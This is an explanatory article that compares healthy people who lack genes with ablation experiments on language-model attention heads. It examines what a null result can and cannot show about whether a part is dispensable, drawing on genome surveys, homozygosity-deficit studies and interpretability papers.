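# Genes that healthy people can lack, and what ablation studies can show about dispensable parts of AI systems

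## Deleted genes, ablated components and the inference from both

Geneticists who sequence many people's DNA keep finding healthy adults with no working copy of some gene. Similarly, AI researchers who disable one part of a trained model sometimes find that the model performs about as well as before. In both fields, people have concluded that a part is not needed because nothing seems to be wrong without it. *An integrated map of structural variation in 2,504 human genomes* (Sudmant, Rausch and Gardner, 2015) reports that 240 genes "appear 'dispensable'" because some normal individuals lacked both copies. For AI models, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the procedure as removing a component, measuring the change in performance and inferring from that change how necessary the component is.

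A part is dispensable if it can be removed without loss, but calling it dispensable is incomplete without saying which other parts were still in place. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, took their method from neuroscience, where researchers have long studied brains through the effects of damage. They deleted units of an artificial neural network and noted that losing one or two has little effect, while losing most of them has a large one. Each unit therefore appears dispensable when deleted alone, but this doesn't show that the network can do without all of them.

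### How a person comes to lack a gene

Humans have more than 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. Most come in two copies, one inherited from each parent. One copy is often enough, so the informative cases are people who have lost both.

In a homozygous deletion, a stretch of DNA is missing from both copies of the chromosome. In other cases, most of the gene is present but has a loss-of-function variant, a change that should, going by the sequence, stop the gene from producing a working protein. One altered letter can create a stop signal partway through the instructions. Cells read those instructions three letters at a time, so gaining or losing one or two letters causes a frameshift, which garbles everything after that point.

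A person is a human knockout for a gene if both copies are deleted or predicted not to work. The two copies can have different faults. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 44,028 British South Asians* lists 2,991 genes with "putative human knockouts", and for 249 of them some people had a different damaging variant in each copy. *Insights from human NF-κB knockouts*, a review, estimates that an average healthy person has 20 to 50 completely inactivated genes. *Deficit of homozygosity among 1.52 million individuals* reports 4,785 genes knocked out in at least one person, counting everyone sequenced for it and for earlier studies.

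"Putative" is a fair word because a prediction from sequence can be wrong. In *Homozygous loss-of-function variants in European cosmopolitan and isolate populations*, Kaiser, Svinti and colleagues (2015) began with 1,084 premature stops and 1,185 frameshifts that seemed to affect both copies of a gene in at least one of 1,432 people. After strict filtering, they kept 94 of the stops and 79 of the frameshifts. They judged most of the rest to be sequencing errors, errors in the reference genome or changes that leave the gene working. When they rechecked 33 doubtful variants with a slower and more reliable sequencing method, they confirmed 13. Even a correctly read variant may leave the protein working if it lies near the end of the gene or if a second variant nearby restores the reading frame.

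People who lack a gene are not necessarily healthy. In *A genome-wide deletion map in 125,730 individuals*, McGuigan, Pagnamenta and colleagues (2026) found homozygous deletions that together cover 6.92% of the human genome, which they take as evidence that people can tolerate substantial loss of sequence. But 58,022 of the people studied had a rare disease, and in 295 of them a homozygous deletion was the likely cause. A map like this mostly shows which deletions people can survive.

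### How researchers ablate part of a language model

A language model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that training adjusts, which are organised into layers that run one after another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use heavily because it is easy to analyse, has 124 million weights and 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads (144 in all), small units that copy information from earlier words to the current position.

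*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared medium through which the heads communicate. The stream works like a running total. Each component reads the total so far and adds its own output for later components to read. Ablation, which means disabling a part to see what changes, is therefore technically simple, because the researcher only has to replace one term of the sum and let the rest of the calculation proceed. Unless stated otherwise, researchers do not retrain the model afterwards.

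There are three common replacements. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output on an input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input.

- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of the output, which removes both μ and δ(x).
- Mean ablation puts μ in its place, which removes only δ(x).
- Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on some other input x′, that is, μ + δ(x′).

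The choice between zero and mean ablation can decide the result. Wang prefers mean ablation because later components are calibrated to the head's usual average, so zeroing the head disrupts them and exaggerates its importance. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, also regards zeroing as generally unprincipled, except for units whose resting value is 0. But mean ablation can understate a head's importance, because a head that contributes only a useful constant will look idle. It also requires a representative average, which was hard to construct for the open-ended mathematics problems in *Thinking Sparks!* because they vary so much in length and content. One sensible precaution is to run the experiment with both mean and zero replacement, as *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) does.

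An ablation can also miss its target, just as a gene predicted to be knocked out may still work. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code meant to zero one head of GPT-2 small. The code acted after the layer had mixed the outputs of its 12 heads, so it erased a slice of the mixture instead of removing a single head. The effects measured with this code for the 144 heads had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a corrected version, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

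### Four reasons for a null result

If the part really is gone and the researcher measures no change, this null result has at least four possible explanations.

The part may do nothing. Kaiser and colleagues found that genes for smell receptors were heavily over-represented among their knockouts, which is consistent with natural selection having largely stopped maintaining those genes. But a part may also be inactive only at the moment. Boldhaus, Greil and Klemm (2011), in *Prediction of lethal and synthetically lethal knock-outs in regulatory networks*, simulated networks of nodes that switch one another on and off, and counted a knockout as lethal if it disturbed a chosen stable state. Knocking out a node that is already off in that state cannot disturb the state, although the same node might be on in a different one.

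Another part may already do the same job, which is called redundancy. Some of the genes that healthy people lack belong to families with overlapping functions. *Natural Knockouts*, a review, takes this to suggest that a backup exists elsewhere in the genome. The candidate is often a paralogue, a gene related to another in the same genome through an ancient duplication. Mueller connects redundancy in AI systems to overdetermination, an old problem in philosophy. If two causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing only one leaves the effect in place, so a method that removes causes one at a time will miss both.

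Other parts may also compensate for a lost part by changing what they contribute. In a neural network, this can happen during the same run in which the researcher ablates the component, and researchers then call it self-repair. The weights don't change; later components receive a different input and respond differently to it. GPT-2's name-copying heads and their backups are the standard example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the main component is present. In the paper's construction, the two have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and an ablation effect of zero. Removing the backup does damage only after the main component is gone.

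Finally, the test may miss the harm. *Insights from human NF-κB knockouts* reports that people without the gene IRF7 are healthy but highly susceptible to life-threatening influenza. A check-up between epidemics would find nothing wrong. The review adds that many sequencing studies recorded no health information. A model's accuracy score can also miss the effect of an ablation. Huang tested GPT-2 small on simple addition, where it got 0.0% right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. On a word-copying task it got 99.5% right, and removing a head there can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

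These explanations can hold together. A gene might have a partial backup and also matter only during an infection.

### A toy example and the sign of the interaction

Removing parts together, or joint ablation in the AI case, helps to separate the explanations. Take a system that scores 10 points, with two parts A and B, and let Δ stand for the number of points a removal costs. The interaction is the cost of removing both minus the two separate costs:

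interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part alone suffices for all 10 points | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| The parts work in series, so the score needs both | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Each part adds 5 points independently | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| A does all the work and B does nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Removing B alone causes no loss in either the first row or the last, although B can fully substitute for A in the first and contributes nothing in the last. Removing A and B together distinguishes these two cases, but it does not distinguish redundancy from compensation, because the results are the same whether B was working all along or stayed idle until A was removed. Separating those two explanations requires measuring B's own contribution before and after the loss of A.

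When the outcome is survival, the first row describes synthetic lethality, in which losing either of two genes is survivable but losing both is fatal. A pairwise test would miss three interchangeable parts, because removing any two causes no loss and every pairwise interaction is 0, while removing all three causes a loss of 10. The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. If A and B each add 5 to a model's margin in favour of the right answer, and an answer counts as right whenever the margin is above 4, then either part is enough to get the answer right. But each removal still lowers the margin by 5, so neither part can replace the other when the outcome is the margin.

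Gong and colleagues define the interaction of two components with the same formula, and *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies it to a model with 1.5 billion weights. Other authors reverse the sign. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) discuss scores based on the gain from adding parts, where a positive value conventionally indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. In the first row of the table, adding A, B or both to an empty system gains 10, so a gain-based score is −10, which still indicates redundancy.

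Researchers use the word "redundancy" for opposite patterns. Wang mean-ablated a community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small and destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. Ablating the three subsets that make up the community separately destroyed 60.8%, 1.9% and 13.5%, for a total of 76.2%. Wang calls the excess "the signature of redundancy". Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found the reverse in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two related internal features together had about 0.74 times the effect of the two separate ablations added together, and for three features the ratio fell to 0.59. The damage overlaps because once one feature is gone, removing the next has less left to disrupt. Parts in series produce this pattern, so it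 does not show that either feature could stand in for the other.

Both patterns can occur in one experiment. In Wang's, ablating the five heads that do the copying destroys 60.8% of the ability. Ablating the other 25 heads in the community together destroys 72.9%, while ablating the two subsets that make up those 25 separately destroys 1.9% and 13.5%, an interaction of +57.5 points. Ablating all 30 heads destroys 94.7%, so the interaction between the five copying heads and the other 25 is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9, or −39.0 points. Some of that negative value is unavoidable, since a model can hardly lose much more than 100% of an ability. Whether the community is redundant therefore depends on how one divides it.

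From here on, "redundancy" means only that another part can already do the same job. A positive interaction, where removing two parts together does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone, is evidence for redundancy or compensation, but a negative interaction is not.

### What a claim of dispensability has to specify

Verdicts on the same gene can conflict. *Polymorphic pseudogenes in the human genome* cites three knockout experiments in human cell lines that covered the gene AGAP6; two rated it non-essential and one essential. The paper describes essentiality as a conditional trait that depends on the environment and on the rest of the genome. A claim that a gene or a model component is dispensable therefore needs five things spelled out:

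1. What is missing, and how it came to be missing. A deletion and a loss-of-function variant leave different remains, as do zero and mean ablation.
2. When the loss happened. A person with an inherited homozygous deletion developed without the gene from the start. An ablated head disappears from a finished model whose other parts took shape alongside it.
3. What else was present: a working paralogue, for instance, or the other 143 heads.
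4. The conditions. For a person these include diet, infections and age, and for a model the inputs it receives.
5. The outcome that someone measured. Survival, fertility and the absence of a diagnosis are different outcomes, and so are a model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer.

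## The 240 genes found missing in the 1000 Genomes Project

The 1000 Genomes Project sequenced people from around the world to find genetic variants with a frequency of at least 1% in the populations studied. Its final dataset covers 2,504 people from 26 populations. Sudmant and colleagues searched it for structural variants, which they defined as changes to at least 50 letters of DNA, and analysed 5,819 homozygous deletions. Deletions at 204 sites knocked out 240 genes. Most of these deletions occurred in more than one population, and more than 80% of the losses were absent from earlier surveys.

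Sudmant and colleagues' wording becomes firmer as the paper goes on. In the results, they write that the genes "appear" dispensable because "normal individuals" can lack them, but in the discussion they call them "nonessential human genes".

### Finding a deletion in short reads

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short pieces, here about 100 letters long, and software matches each piece to a reference genome. The average coverage was 7.4-fold, so a typical position appeared in about seven pieces. A person with one copy of a stretch instead of the usual two should have about half as many pieces there, and a person with no copies should have none.

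A long gap is very unlikely to arise by chance. At this coverage, about 0.074 pieces start at each position. If pieces landed at random, the probability that none would touch a stretch of L letters present in both copies would be about e^(−0.074 × (L + 99)). That is roughly 1 in 60,000 for 50 letters and negligible for 1,000. Short deletions are harder to classify. If a person lacks only one copy of a 50-letter stretch, there is about a 1 in 250 chance that no pieces from the other copy will appear, and the person will seem to lack both.

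Repetitive DNA causes a different problem, because a piece from it may match several places in the reference. Sudmant and colleagues ran nine detection algorithms and checked the results with other laboratory methods. They estimated that at most 5.4% of the deletions in any size or frequency class were false. If that upper limit applied to the 204 sites, about 11 would be false. The search also missed some real deletions, finding 88% of those that deeper sequencing detected. More recently, researchers resequenced 1,019 people with a method that reads much longer pieces, and ecancer's *Human genome re-read greatly expands catalogue of large genetic variation* reports that 14.5% of the deletions they found were in no earlier catalogue. The list of 240 genes is therefore probably incomplete, and it may include a few genes that nobody in the sample lacked.

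### The case for calling the genes dispensable

Sudmant and colleagues found that the 240 genes are not highly conserved, meaning that their sequences have changed relatively freely over evolutionary time. The genes also scored 0.74 on a measure of tolerance to change, based on how much single-letter variation people carry in a gene, while known disease genes scored 0.43. Across the whole genome, deletions hit coding sequence less often than expected by chance, and the shortfall was larger for common deletions than for rare ones. Apparently, natural selection removes many gene-damaging deletions before they spread, but it has acted less strongly against changes to these genes.

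None of this evidence depends on how healthy the 2,504 participants were, so it provides useful independent support. But it describes the genes as a group, and one important gene among 239 unimportant ones would barely change the group's score.

The best argument for the inference is that reaching adulthood without a gene is a demanding test of whether people need it. Knocking out a gene in cultured cells shows whether those cells keep growing in a dish. But the people in this sample who lack a gene developed from embryos, survived childhood and reached adulthood without it, in 26 populations with different diets, climates and infections. If a gene were indispensable to any of those steps, no adult should lack it.

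*Human PTCHD3 nulls* (Ghahramani Seno, Kwan and colleagues, 2011) describes one such person. A deletion of 102,624 letters had removed the gene PTCHD3 from both copies of the woman's chromosome 10. She had no apparent abnormality, although the gene is active in many tissues of other people, including the brain, heart and kidney. She had three children, all of whom have autism and inherited one copy of the deletion. The researchers found the family while studying autism, but the deletion was not significantly more common in people with autism (8 of 604) than in controls (31 of 4,552).

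The same study reported two fathers, each with a deletion in one copy of PTCHD3 and a frameshift in the other, as evidence that men do not need the gene to be fertile, although earlier work had suggested a role in sperm movement. But one of the two frameshifts does not affect a shorter version of the protein, so the man with that frameshift may not have lacked the gene completely.

### What "normal individuals" meant

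The 1000 Genomes Project had almost no information about its participants' health. The International Genome Sample Resource (IGSR), which now maintains the data, explains in *The 1000 Genomes Project* that the samples are anonymous and have no medical data, and that all participants declared themselves healthy when they donated. IGSR's *Can I get phenotype, gender and family relationship information for the individuals?* adds that all donors were over 18 and that the project collected no health information because anyone can download the data.

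An adult's declaration of good health rules out early death and most severe childhood disease, but the person could still have undiscovered infertility, a disease that starts later in life, or a weakness that only a particular infection would expose. Later researchers could look for such harm by linking knockouts to health records, or by checking whether fewer people lack a gene than chance predicts.

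Even a thorough medical examination of people who lack a gene can be uninformative if those people would not use the gene anyway. Kaiser and colleagues found a frameshift in BMP15, a gene on the X chromosome, in nine men from Orkney. Men have a single X chromosome, so these men had no intact copy, but BMP15 is active only in the ovaries. The researchers found no woman with the frameshift on both X chromosomes. Earlier studies had linked faults in BMP15 to female infertility, and the nine men's good health is not evidence against that link.

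The list of 240 genes contains more genes with immunoglobulin domains, structural units found in many immune proteins, than chance would predict. Sudmant and colleagues suggest that losing such genes may help explain why people differ in their susceptibility to disease, which is a reason for caution about calling the genes dispensable.

### Checking that a gene is really absent

Before asking whether people can do without a gene, researchers must confirm that they really lack it. Kaiser and colleagues explain that sequencing errors fall fairly evenly across the genome, but real losses are rare in genes that selection protects, so errors make up a larger share of the apparent losses in those genes. Suppose that an error makes 1 person in 1,000 appear to lack any given gene. Errors would then account for about 9% of the apparent losses of a tolerant gene that 1 person in 100 truly lacks, but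 about 91% for a protected gene that only 1 person in 10,000 truly lacks.

When Kaiser and colleagues rechecked doubtful variants, 20 failed. Twelve of these did not exist, three were present in only one copy of the gene, and two were deletions that removed a multiple of three letters and so kept the reading frame intact. The other three gave unclear results.

Rausell, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Common homozygosity for predicted loss-of-function variants reveals both redundant and advantageous effects*, reduced the role of chance errors by studying only common losses. They used two overlapping databases, covering 60,706 and 123,136 people, and looked for predicted loss-of-function variants that more than 1% of some population carried in both copies of a gene. They found 207 variants in 190 genes. They then inspected the variants by hand and rejected 28 of them:

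| Why the gene was not lost | Variants rejected |
|---|---|
| A second change next to the first turns the supposed stop signal into an ordinary change of one amino acid | 10 |
| A second insertion or deletion nearby restores the reading frame | 8 |
| A change at a splice site, where the cell cuts and rejoins the gene's message, leaves the signal for cutting intact | 6 |
| Software had probably matched DNA from an alternative version of the region to the wrong place (HLA-A) | 1 |
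| The reference genome contains a rare version of the gene, so nearly everyone looks abnormal (ZNF852) | 1 |
| The protein probably starts after the variant (CLDN16) | 1 |
| The variant produces a slightly longer protein, which is the usual form in humans (TMEM216) | 1 |

Sequencing more people does not remove errors like these, because they recur in everyone who carries the variant. More than 70% of people have the TMEM216 variant in both copies of the gene, although real faults in that gene cause Joubert syndrome, a serious developmental disorder. The 18 errors in the first two rows arose because the software judged each variant separately. Rausell and colleagues found them by checking the original sequencing pieces, where both changes appear side by side.

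After this inspection, 179 variants in 166 genes remained. Earlier experiments had confirmed for only 11 of these variants that the gene stops working, and Rausell and colleagues expect that some of the others are not real losses.

Their work cannot directly correct the list of 240, because they considered only insertions and deletions shorter than 50 letters. The most common fault in the table also does not affect large deletions, since no neighbouring variant can restore deleted DNA. But a deletion may remove only part of a gene. Sudmant and colleagues describe one that removed a single segment of SPINK14. When much of a gene remains, researchers still need to find out whether it makes a working protein.

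### Why so many people can lack the same gene

Of the 166 genes, 41 are for smell receptors. The other 125 also show signs of weak selection, and they have more paralogues than other genes do. Few are active throughout the body or specifically in the brain. For 62 of the 125, the loss exceeded the 1% threshold in at least three of the five populations studied, so tolerance of it doesn't seem to depend on one population's genetic background. For another 48, it did so in only one population.

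A high frequency still does not prove that a gene is useless. *Autozygome Sequencing Expands the Horizon of Human Knockout Research* points out that a truly dispensable gene should accumulate many different broken versions, since selection would remove none of them. The variety of broken versions could therefore be an alternative measure of dispensability to the frequency of any one version. A table in Rausell and colleagues shows that only 9 of the 166 genes have more than one common loss-of-function variant. This is weak evidence against dispensability because the table leaves out rarer variants, but it raises the question of why a single broken version became common.

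One possible answer is chance, and another is that losing the gene was an advantage. Rausell and colleagues looked for two traces of such an advantage. A favoured variant may be much more common in some populations than in others. If it spread recently, its carriers also tend to share a long stretch of the surrounding DNA, because there has been little time for that stretch to break up. They could test 68 of the 179 variants, and eight showed both traces strongly. For five of the eight there was no obvious benefit. The clearest cases involve infections:

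- People without a working FUT2 gene resist norovirus and rotavirus, which infect the gut. But studies have also associated the loss with Crohn's disease and with various bacterial infections, including ear infections.
- The APOL3 variant occurs only in African populations, at frequencies of 15–33%. The gene is involved in defence against African trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Rausell and colleagues suggest that a related protein, APOL1, may fight infection better when APOL3 is not bound to it. The variant has also been linked to kidney disease.

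Selection can favour the loss of a gene only if having the gene affects survival or reproduction. A favoured loss is therefore evidence that the gene does something, even though its absence is common and most people without it seem well.

TLR5 is harder to classify. The gene makes a sensor for flagellin, a protein in the tails of bacteria, and a common variant stops cells from responding to it. Rausell and colleagues think that other flagellin sensors may give enough protection, which would make TLR5 redundant. But Kaiser and colleagues note that earlier work associated the gene with susceptibility to Legionnaires' disease, so the other sensors may give enough protection against most bacteria but not against the one that causes this disease.

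### The 2026 deletion map

McGuigan and colleagues mapped deletions in about 50 times as many people as Sudmant and colleagues did. They catalogued 535,699 high-confidence homozygous deletions, which cover 6.92% of the genome, or 4.58% excluding the sex chromosomes. The sex chromosomes raise the percentage partly because men have only one X and one Y, so a single deletion leaves them with no copy of the deleted sequence.

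The 6.92% figure adds up deletions from many people, each of whom had the rest of the genome to rely on, so it doesn't show that one person could lose that much of the genome and live. The 240 genes are also a total across many people, and nobody has shown that one person could lack them all. Kaiser and colleagues found a median of only seven to ten knockouts per person, depending on the population, among the premature stops and frameshifts they studied.

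Also, 46% of the participants in the map had a rare disease, so they are not a sample of healthy people. In 295 patients, the illness probably came from a homozygous deletion in a coding part of a known disease gene. Another 32 patients had suspicious deletions outside the coding sequence, and 19 of those deletions disrupted the region where a gene's activity begins. A gene can therefore stop working even when its protein-coding sequence is intact.

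McGuigan and colleagues also found 43 genes with no known link to rare disease in which at least two people had a homozygous deletion and similar symptoms. One is PDC, a candidate cause of Leber congenital amaurosis, which severely impairs sight from early life. In a catalogue without health information, these deletions would look the same as harmless ones. Doctors can use lists of dispensable genes to decide what to ignore when making a diagnosis, so if a gene is listed by mistake, they may overlook the cause of a patient's illness. The Imagine Institute's *What are dispensable genes and which is their functional role in humans?*, an account of Rausell and colleagues' work, recommends using the variants they identified to exclude possible causes of disease.

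## Missing homozygotes and the health records of people who lack a gene

A list of people who lack a gene leaves out anyone who died before birth because they lacked it. Geneticists can still estimate how many people are missing, because a variant's frequency in a population predicts how many people should have it in both copies of the gene. If far fewer people do, the gene is probably needed.

### How many homozygotes to expect

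Suppose a loss-of-function variant has an allele frequency of q, meaning that a fraction q of all copies of the gene in the population carry it. If people choose partners without regard to the variant (random mating), a child inherits it from each parent with probability q. A fraction q² of people should then be homozygotes, with the variant in both copies, and a fraction 2q(1 − q) should be heterozygotes, with one damaged copy and one intact one. Heterozygotes are far more common and usually survive, so researchers can estimate q even if no homozygote has ever lived.

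With q = 0.001, about 1 person in 500 is a heterozygote and 1 in a million is a homozygote. That predicts 0.0025 homozygotes among 2,504 people and 1.5 among 1.5 million. When the expected number is λ, the probability of finding none by chance is about e^(−λ). For a variant that does no harm at all, this gives:

| Allele frequency q | Expected in 2,504 people | Chance of finding none | Expected in 1.52 million | Chance of finding none |
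|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000025 | over 99.9% | 0.015 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 99.7% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 99% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 78% | 152 | practically 0 |

So if a gene is not among the 240 that Sudmant and colleagues found missing in their 2,504 people, this is almost no evidence that people need it.

Most genes are even harder to study than the second row suggests. Minikel, Karczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating drug targets through human loss-of-function genetic variation*, added up the frequencies of all the loss-of-function variants they could find in each of 19,194 genes. For the median gene, they expect six knockouts per billion people. For about a quarter of genes, they would not expect any even if everyone on Earth were sequenced, assuming unrelated parents. They also point out that it takes fewer people to show that a loss is survivable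 than to show that it is fatal, because one living knockout is enough to show survival, while showing that a loss is fatal requires a sample so large that finding no knockouts by chance would be very unlikely.

Homozygotes are much more common among children of related parents. Let F be the fraction of a person's genome in which both copies come from the same recent ancestor. In that fraction, a variant in one copy is also in the other, so the expected share of homozygotes is Fq + (1 − F)q². In one group of people whose parents were second cousins or closer, F averaged 5.8%. With q = 0.001, this raises the expected number of homozygotes from 1 to 59 per million. For the median gene, Minikel and colleagues estimate a rise from six per billion to five per million.

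### Twenty-five genes with too few homozygotes

Oddsson, Sulem and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest search of this kind in *Deficit of homozygosity among 1.52 million individuals*, with participants from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden and the UK. They sequenced the whole genomes of about 197,000 people and used these to infer rare variants in the rest. Because allele frequencies differ between countries, they calculated the expected number of homozygotes in each population and added these up. They counted a deficit as strong if they found no more than 10% of the expected number.

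Errors in reading or inferring DNA could also make homozygotes seem to be missing. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers checked how often equally strong deficits appeared in variants that lie between genes, most of which should not affect survival. For loss-of-function variants, they required at least five expected homozygotes and estimated that fewer than 4% of the deficits above that threshold were false.

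They found strong deficits of homozygotes in 25 genes, 19 with loss-of-function variants and six with milder changes, such as the swap of one amino acid for another. They expected 452 homozygotes for these variants in total and found eight. Only ten of the 19 loss-of-function genes pass a stricter correction for the number of genes tested, so some of the others are less certain.

The most striking case is a variant in DHCR7, a gene for an enzyme that cells use to make cholesterol. About 100 people were expected to have the variant in both copies of the gene, but nobody did. In a sample of 2,504 people with the same mix of frequencies, the expected number would have been 0.16, so finding none would not have been surprising.

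Mice without DHCR7 die before birth, but human cell lines grow without it, so it counts as non-essential in cell-line screens. The cell lines may manage because cultured cells can usually take up cholesterol from the fluid they grow in. A person can therefore need a gene during development even if cells in a dish grow without it. Of the 19 loss-of-function genes, eight are non-essential in cell lines. Mice also survive without one of these eight, CENPF, but Oddsson and colleagues found no human homozygotes where they expected 10.5.

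Conversely, of the 96 genes that are essential in cell lines and had enough expected homozygotes to test, only 11 showed a strong deficit of homozygotes in people. Some of the remaining 85 may have variants that look damaging but leave a working protein. The researchers give the same warning about their list of observed knockouts.

The method could test only the 1,258 genes with loss-of-function variants common enough to give five expected homozygotes, which requires a frequency of about 0.18% in a sample of this size. The researchers note that most recessive lethal variants are probably rarer. They found no strong deficit of homozygotes for any variant with a frequency above about 1.4%, presumably because selection usually keeps such harmful variants below that frequency. Even at 1.4%, a harmless variant would give only 0.5 expected homozygotes among the 2,504 people in the 1000 Genomes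 sample, which was therefore too small to reveal any of these 25 genes.

### Early death and under-sampling of the ill

Homozygotes may be missing because they died or because they were too ill to take part. Let s be a homozygote's chance of surviving to the age of recruitment, relative to other people, and r the relative chance that a surviving homozygote ends up in the sample. Then

observed ÷ expected ≈ s × r

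A ratio of 0.1 could mean that nine in ten homozygotes die young, or that they all survive but are a tenth as likely as other people to enrol. The second is realistic for some groups in the study, such as Danish blood donors and UK Biobank, whose volunteers joined between the ages of 40 and 69. Other participants were hospital patients, and a Norwegian group included newborns, so illness would not have kept people out of every group equally.

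Family histories can separate the two explanations. If both partners are heterozygotes, each conception has a one in four chance of being a homozygote. Oddsson and colleagues identified 21 Icelandic couples who both carried a loss-of-function variant in DHCR7, and 14 of the women had had at least one miscarriage. Their odds of having had one were 5.3 times those of women in matched couples without the variant. Couples in which only one partner was a carrier had no excess of miscarriages. In the few homozygotes that doctors have reported, the pregnancy failed or the child had a severe form of Smith-Lemli-Opitz syndrome, a developmental disorder, and died before three months of age. Death therefore explains the deficit of DHCR7 homozygotes much better than reluctance to enrol.

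The evidence for the other genes is weaker. Across 14 of them, 43 of 119 carrier couples had experienced a miscarriage, about 1.6 times the normal odds, but no single gene showed a convincing effect. For ATP5PB, the researchers expected about 16 homozygotes and found none, yet only seven of 24 carrier couples reported a miscarriage, hardly more than in the comparison group. Cell lines cannot grow without ATP5PB, so embryos that lack it may die before the woman knows she is pregnant. A questionnaire about miscarriages would miss such losses, but 24 couples are too few to be sure that this is what happens.

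Eleven of the 25 genes had no known link to disease. The researchers argue that if losing one of them made people ill after birth, doctors would probably have noticed, so the deaths are likely to occur early in development. This is plausible, but it relies on doctors having linked a few very ill children to the right gene.

A normal number of homozygotes is much weaker evidence of health than a deficit is of harm, because the count includes infertile adults and people who will fall ill later. Even early deaths can go undetected if losing the gene kills only some of the people who lack it. Suppose it kills half of them. If five homozygotes were expected, researchers would typically find two or three, but chance alone produces two or fewer about 12% of the time. A larger sample would make the shortfall clear, but the shortfall would still not meet the 10% criterion.

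### Living adults with measurable effects

Researchers need medical records to learn how knockouts fare. Genes & Health, a study of British Pakistani and Bangladeshi adults, links participants' DNA to their National Health Service records. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 44,028 British South Asians* (Kim, DeBoever and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of the participants have parents who are second cousins or closer. As a result, the study contains 2.44 times as many people with two damaged copies of a gene as it would if mating were random.

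This is why a fairly small study could find knockouts in 2,991 genes. Five other datasets, with a total of about 1.4 million people, had yielded 7,348 such genes, and Genes & Health added 546. *Meta-analysis across six global biobanks identifies recessive coding associations* (Lassen, Kalantzis and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the total to 8,925, more than 40% of all protein-coding genes.

If a knockout in a living adult were enough to make a gene dispensable, all of these genes would qualify. But in Genes & Health, 368 of the genes with homozygous loss-of-function variants are already known to cause recessive disease, meaning disease that appears when both copies are faulty. For some of their variants, including those in LPL and ABCC2 below, the medical records show signs of the disease. The other three genes in the table are drug targets, and the people without them also had markedly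 unusual blood tests:

| Gene lost | People | Measurement | Level in knockouts | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPL | 1 | Triglycerides (blood fats) | 15.7 mmol/l | 1.5 mmol/l |
| ABCC2 | 1 | Bilirubin, which causes jaundice | 56 μmol/l | 7 μmol/l |
| IGF1R | 1 | HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | 89 mmol/mol | 40 mmol/mol |
| APOC3 | 1 | Triglycerides | 49.6 mg/dl | 131.1 mg/dl |
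| SLC10A2 | 2 | LDL cholesterol | 50.3 and 36.3 mg/dl | 106.3 and 116.0 mg/dl |

The person without LPL lived to adulthood but was plainly not healthy, and had also had acute pancreatitis, type 2 diabetes and a fatty, inflamed liver. The person without APOC3 had triglycerides 62% below the comparison level, a change that doctors usually welcome. Drugs that suppress APOC3 lower triglycerides by 44–77% in trials. Lacking APOC3 therefore does have an effect, though it may well be a beneficial one.

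IGF1R is a weaker example. The patient with the IGF1R knockout had very high blood sugar despite taking the maximum doses of three diabetes drugs, and high blood sugar also occurred in trials of two antibodies that block IGF1R. But diabetes is common, and this patient could have it for other reasons. The frameshift also begins at amino acid 1,343 of a protein with fewer than 1,400, so much of the protein might remain intact. The case supports a link that the drug trials had already suggested, but it could hardly establish that link alone.

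The SLC10A2 results show why researchers need to study people who have lost both copies of a gene. Heterozygotes had an average LDL cholesterol of 114.1 mg/dl, almost the same as the 116.0 mg/dl of people with two intact copies. Researchers who studied only heterozygotes would have concluded that the gene has no influence on cholesterol.

Health records can also support a claim that losing a gene doesn't cause a specific harm. HSD17B13 belongs to a family of genes involved in processing steroid hormones, so blocking it with a drug could conceivably affect fertility. Kim and colleagues found four people who lack the gene: three women who had successful pregnancies and a man whose record was unremarkable. Four people are too few to rule out a moderate reduction in fertility, but the women's pregnancies make it unlikely that women need the gene to have children.

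Losing a gene can have an effect that no medical record would contain. Narasimhan, Xue and Tyler-Smith (2016), in *Human Knockout Carriers*, describe a healthy mother with no working copy of PRDM9, a gene that helps determine where chromosomes exchange pieces of DNA when the body makes eggs or sperm. Researchers compared her genome with her child's and confirmed that the exchanges had occurred in an altered pattern. They knew to look for this because they already knew what the gene does. For a gene of unknown function, nobody would know what to measure.

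### Why a search for harm can find nothing

*Insights from human NF-κB knockouts* cites a reassuring earlier study, in which people with knockouts did not receive more prescriptions or consult medical staff more often than others. The review considers these measures a good proxy for health. But the result is an average over many different genes. If 1 knockout in 20 doubled the number of consultations and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by only 5%, and a modest study could easily miss it.

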